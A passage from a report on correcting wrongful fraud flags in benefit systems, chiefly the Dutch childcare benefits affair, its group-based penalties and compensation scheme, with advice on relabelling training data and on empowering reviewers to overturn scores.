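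5. Notify the people affected. Ana needs to know that the operator flagged her because of an error in somebody else's record, what it has reversed and how to claim for her losses. She doesn't need to know that the record was C's.
6. Keep the false label out of retraining. The operator should relabel C as "cleared" instead of deleting the case, since an honest person who looked suspicious is a useful example. It should also remove any label that Ana got from the model alone. One label can matter a great deal when there are few of them. The Danish maternity-benefit model learned from about 25 known frauds, so a single mistake would be 4 percent of its examples.

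These steps depend on the operator having kept the reasons for each decision. The Dutch government has spent more than six years trying to undo decisions, often without a record of why it made them.

### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

The Dutch childcare benefits affair is the best-documented case of penalties imposed through a shared link. Officials, rather than a graph model, linked parents who used the same childminding agency, in what they called a group approach.

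The Dutch House of Representatives' inquiry report *Unprecedented injustice* (2020) describes how the approach developed. Parents claim childcare allowance from Toeslagen, the benefits department of the tax office. In the spring of 2013, the media exposed a Bulgarian gang that had collected housing and healthcare benefits using fake addresses. That summer the tax office set up a team called CAF (Combiteam Aanpak Facilitators) to pursue "facilitators", people who organised fraud on a large scale.

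The team investigated childcare organisations, among others. Once the tax office saw a risk of fraud at one, it could stop the allowance of every parent who used it, sometimes without warning and in the middle of the year, before anyone had looked at the parent's own case. This was like changing Ana's rule to give her own file no weight and treat a single suspicious neighbour as proof.

Senior officials knew that honest parents could be among them. In 2015 they noted the "dilemma" of an approach in which 80 percent of the parents were in the wrong and 20 percent were not, and decided to involve politicians. That item stayed on their action list for a long time and then disappeared. The 80/20 ratio was an assumption, and the inquiry found no figures to support it.

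The best-known case, CAF 11, involved 232 families. Even if the ratio had been right, about 46 of them would have lost their allowance despite doing nothing wrong. The investigators concluded there was no evidence of fraud at the childcare organisation. In an August 2017 report on the case, the National Ombudsman, who handles complaints about the government, described the treatment of the families as disproportionately harsh.

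The head of the tax office testified that he had made the approach conditional on people being able to get wrong decisions corrected. In practice this was almost impossible. The tax office didn't explain its decisions clearly, handled objections slowly and didn't handle them independently of the official who had made the first assessment. CAF's weekly reports show that case workers doubted that parents were acting in good faith or could prove their claims.

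Two other rules made the penalties much worse. Under the "all or nothing" approach, parents could have to repay the whole year's allowance because of a missing signature or an unpaid part of their own contribution. Parents on low incomes received the largest allowances and so faced the largest demands. If the tax office decided that a parent had acted with intent or gross negligence, it refused a personal repayment plan and demanded the full debt in 24 equal monthly instalments. Parents who couldn't pay risked losing their cars and homes.

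The harm also reached people who had never claimed benefits, and rerunning a model cannot undo it. According to Dagblad010's *Excuses aan uithuisgeplaatste kinderen toeslagen in januari* (2026), authorities removed more than 2,000 children from affected families, whose situation had deteriorated as their debts grew. The government is only now preparing to reassess these children's files, starting with a limited number.

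In November 2019 an official advisory committee concluded that the treatment of the CAF 11 parents amounted to institutional bias. Toeslagen's *What errors were made?* explains that this means officials assumed from the start that people weren't entitled to their benefits, and didn't give them enough opportunity to show otherwise. According to the page, the group method also affected people who received rent, healthcare and child-related benefits through a suspect intermediary, and fraud turned out to have occurred "in only a few cases". Toeslagen gives no number and doesn't specify whether a case is an intermediary or a person, so the statement can't be turned into an error rate, but it is still very far from an assumption that 80 percent were guilty.

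The tax office also had a machine-learning model, separate from the CAF approach. It learned from examples of correct and incorrect applications and used several dozen indicators to pick out applications for manual checks. In 2020 the Dutch data protection authority found that the model had processed data in a discriminatory way from at least March 2016 to October 2018, because one indicator was whether the applicant had Dutch citizenship. DutchNews' *‘Unparalleled wrong’ was done to parents accused of childcare fraud* (2020) reports that the tax office admitted giving 11,000 people extra scrutiny because they had dual nationality. A parent could have been affected by the model, the group approach or both, and each calls for a different correction. An error in the model requires rescoring, but a parent who lost the allowance because of an agency had no score to recalculate.

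### Compensation without individual records

After the Ombudsman's report, the tax office apologised to CAF 11 parents who proved to be entitled to the allowance, but they had to apply individually for damages even though it had penalised them as a group. Officials also treated the case as an isolated incident and continued the forced recovery of debts in other CAF cases until parliament insisted on a halt in November 2019.

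In December 2020 the government took the opposite approach. Under the terms in Toeslagen's *Catshuis Childcare Benefit Scheme*, every household would receive 30,000 euros after a quick first assessment if the tax office had wrongly stopped or reclaimed at least 1,500 euros in childcare benefit, or had refused a repayment plan for that much. Parents could then ask for a full assessment, and would keep the 30,000 euros even if it found they were entitled to less. The government also cancelled their debts to the tax office.

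By October 2026, about 70,000 people had applied and the government had recognised 44,000 of them as victims, according to NPO Radio 1's *Staatssecretaris toeslagenaffaire Palmen wil zichzelf overbodig maken*. The budget is approaching 12 billion euros. The last full assessments were finished by February, according to Ministerie van Financiën's progress letter *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2026), but many parents are still waiting for compensation for further losses, such as lost income.

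More than 20,000 parents had claimed for such losses by June, and the ministry expects about 26,000. The foundation that handles many of these claims settles about 300 a month and must settle at least 675 to meet the government's end-of-2027 deadline, according to Hart van Nederland's *Toeslagenherstel dreigt weer te vertragen, staatssecretaris grijpt opnieuw in* (2026). Dagblad010's *Geïrriteerde Kamer wil concrete actie sneller toeslagenherstel* (2026) reports that the government will probably miss the deadline and that a year's delay would cost about 200 million euros.

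In June 2026 the newspaper NRC reported that at least 20,000 of the 44,000 had not been victims. *Some 20,000 parents wrongly compensated as victims of benefits scandal, sources say* (NL Times, 2026) summarises NRC's report, which draws on seven closely involved sources and on internal emails and memos. The 20,000 had qualified because the tax office supposedly stopped their allowance without first sending them a letter. NRC's sources said that many had received letters, and that politicians and senior officials had ignored warnings about this.

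State secretary Sandra Palmen had explained the origin of the problem in March, in another *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Financiën* (Ministerie van Financiën, 2026). She wrote that officials handling CAF cases by hand had kept no central record of the letters they sent. The people who designed the compensation scheme in 2020 assumed that the records for other parents were just as incomplete, including for those who had received automated letters. They therefore decided to believe a parent who denied receiving a letter if the system held no copy. In the summer of 2024, the ministry learned of a separate database of letters sent and replies received, which government auditors then examined.

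In Ministerie van Financiën's *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Financiën* (3 July 2026), Palmen called NRC's report incorrect and incomplete. She wrote that the database shows only that a standard letter went out, not whether or how a parent responded. This doesn't fit easily with the March description of a database that also holds replies. According to the March letter, though, replies could be missing if parents didn't use the standard form or handed in their papers at an office.

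Palmen's other objection is stronger. Assessors who accepted that a parent had received no letter didn't go on to look for other kinds of unfair treatment, so some of the 20,000 may have been victims for a different reason. Nobody can tell how many. She argued that only fully reassessing every parent could answer the question, but refused to order this because it would be impractical and cause great unrest. The government won't reclaim any money, and Hart van Nederland's *Duizenden toeslagenouders kregen onterecht compensatie, hoeven niets terug te betalen* (2026) reports that the government has no plan to find out how much it paid wrongly. Officials do use the database in objections and appeals.

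There are cheaper ways to get an estimate. In September, the member of parliament Ceulemans (2026) asked the government to count the compensated parents who appear in the database, in *Motie van het lid Ceulemans over de omvang in kaart brengen*. The count would show how many cases are in doubt. To estimate how many payments were wrong, auditors could reassess a random sample. With 400 parents, the estimated share would be accurate to within about five percentage points. The government could promise in advance that nobody would lose money. The main risk is that parents who agree to take part might differ from those who refuse.

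The group approach made both kinds of error likely. A reviewer can later check a reason based on one parent's file, but when officials stop payments because of the parents' agency, the only reason on file is the same for everyone and doesn't show who was honest. The government could then either make every parent prove their case again, which would repeat the original injustice, or believe them and accept some undeserved payments. Believing them was more defensible because the tax office was responsible for the missing evidence. But the ministry says the search for fairness also added procedures, which slowed compensation for the parents with the heaviest losses.

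An operator that flags people through links can avoid this choice if it keeps the records an audit needs, along with the letters it sends and the replies. Keeping these records costs very little compared with the 12 billion euros the Dutch government has budgeted, although that sum also covers errors unrelated to CAF.

### What reviewers need to overturn a score

Correction cannot start until someone decides that a flag is wrong, and the Dutch reviewers lacked the means to decide this. Reviewers most need authority, time and evidence.

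A reviewer with authority can clear a person even when the rule says otherwise. Dutch officials had little room to make exceptions because the benefits law had no hardship clause and the highest administrative court accepted the "all or nothing" approach until 2019. The tax office also had a financial reason not to make exceptions, because it received 25 million euros for extra checks and had to recoup that sum every year by reducing the number of benefits awarded incorrectly. An operator shouldn't set a savings target for the department that reviews its flags. The reviewer should be someone other than the first assessor, and should be able to order corrections for connected people as well as for the person who appealed.

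Reviewers need enough time to read the file, and the person needs a decision before the penalty does lasting damage. Deadlines alone don't ensure this. Under Dutch law parents can claim penalty payments when the government decides late, but in June 2026 the highest administrative court concluded that these payments no longer worked as an incentive in the compensation scheme. A better safeguard is to suspend the penalty automatically while a review is open, so that the operator bears the cost of any delay. In a clear case of organised fraud, the operator could ask a court to keep the person's payments frozen.

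The evidence has to include the neighbours' records, because a reviewer who sees only "0.53" can't overturn Ana's score on any of the grounds for appeal. Dutch parents have had to wait even for their own files. In March, the ministry needed about two months to assemble a file, and about 900 parents were waiting.

Overturn rates show whether reviewers use their powers, but few operators publish them. The Dutch inquiry reported that the tax office rejected about two-thirds of requests for personal repayment plans on grounds of intent or gross negligence, often without a second assessor. This refusal rate doesn't show how many refusals a reviewer would have reversed.

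The closest figures in this audit come from Denmark, where Udbetaling Danmark's control team in 2023 opened no investigation in 29 percent of the cases it took from the "Really single" model, 31 percent of those from "Model abroad" and 58 percent of those from "Fictitious employment". Officials plainly didn't accept every name on the models' lists, although some cases may still have been waiting at the end of the year. The figures cover screening before any penalty, so they don't show how often people win an appeal afterwards.

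An overturn rate is hard to interpret without an estimate of how many flags are wrong. In the worked example based on Belgian companies, about 90 of every 100 flags were false. If reviewers cleared only 10 of every 100 flagged companies, they would leave at least 80 honest ones under suspicion. But if only 10 of every 100 flags were false, a good reviewer would clear about that many.

An operator can test its reviewers by mixing files with known errors into their ordinary work. One could be Ana's file with the false device link, which the login dates disprove. If reviewers clear her when they have the dates but confirm the flag when they see only the score, the missing evidence is the problem. If they confirm the flag either way, the operator should look at their instructions, their workload and their freedom to disagree with the model.
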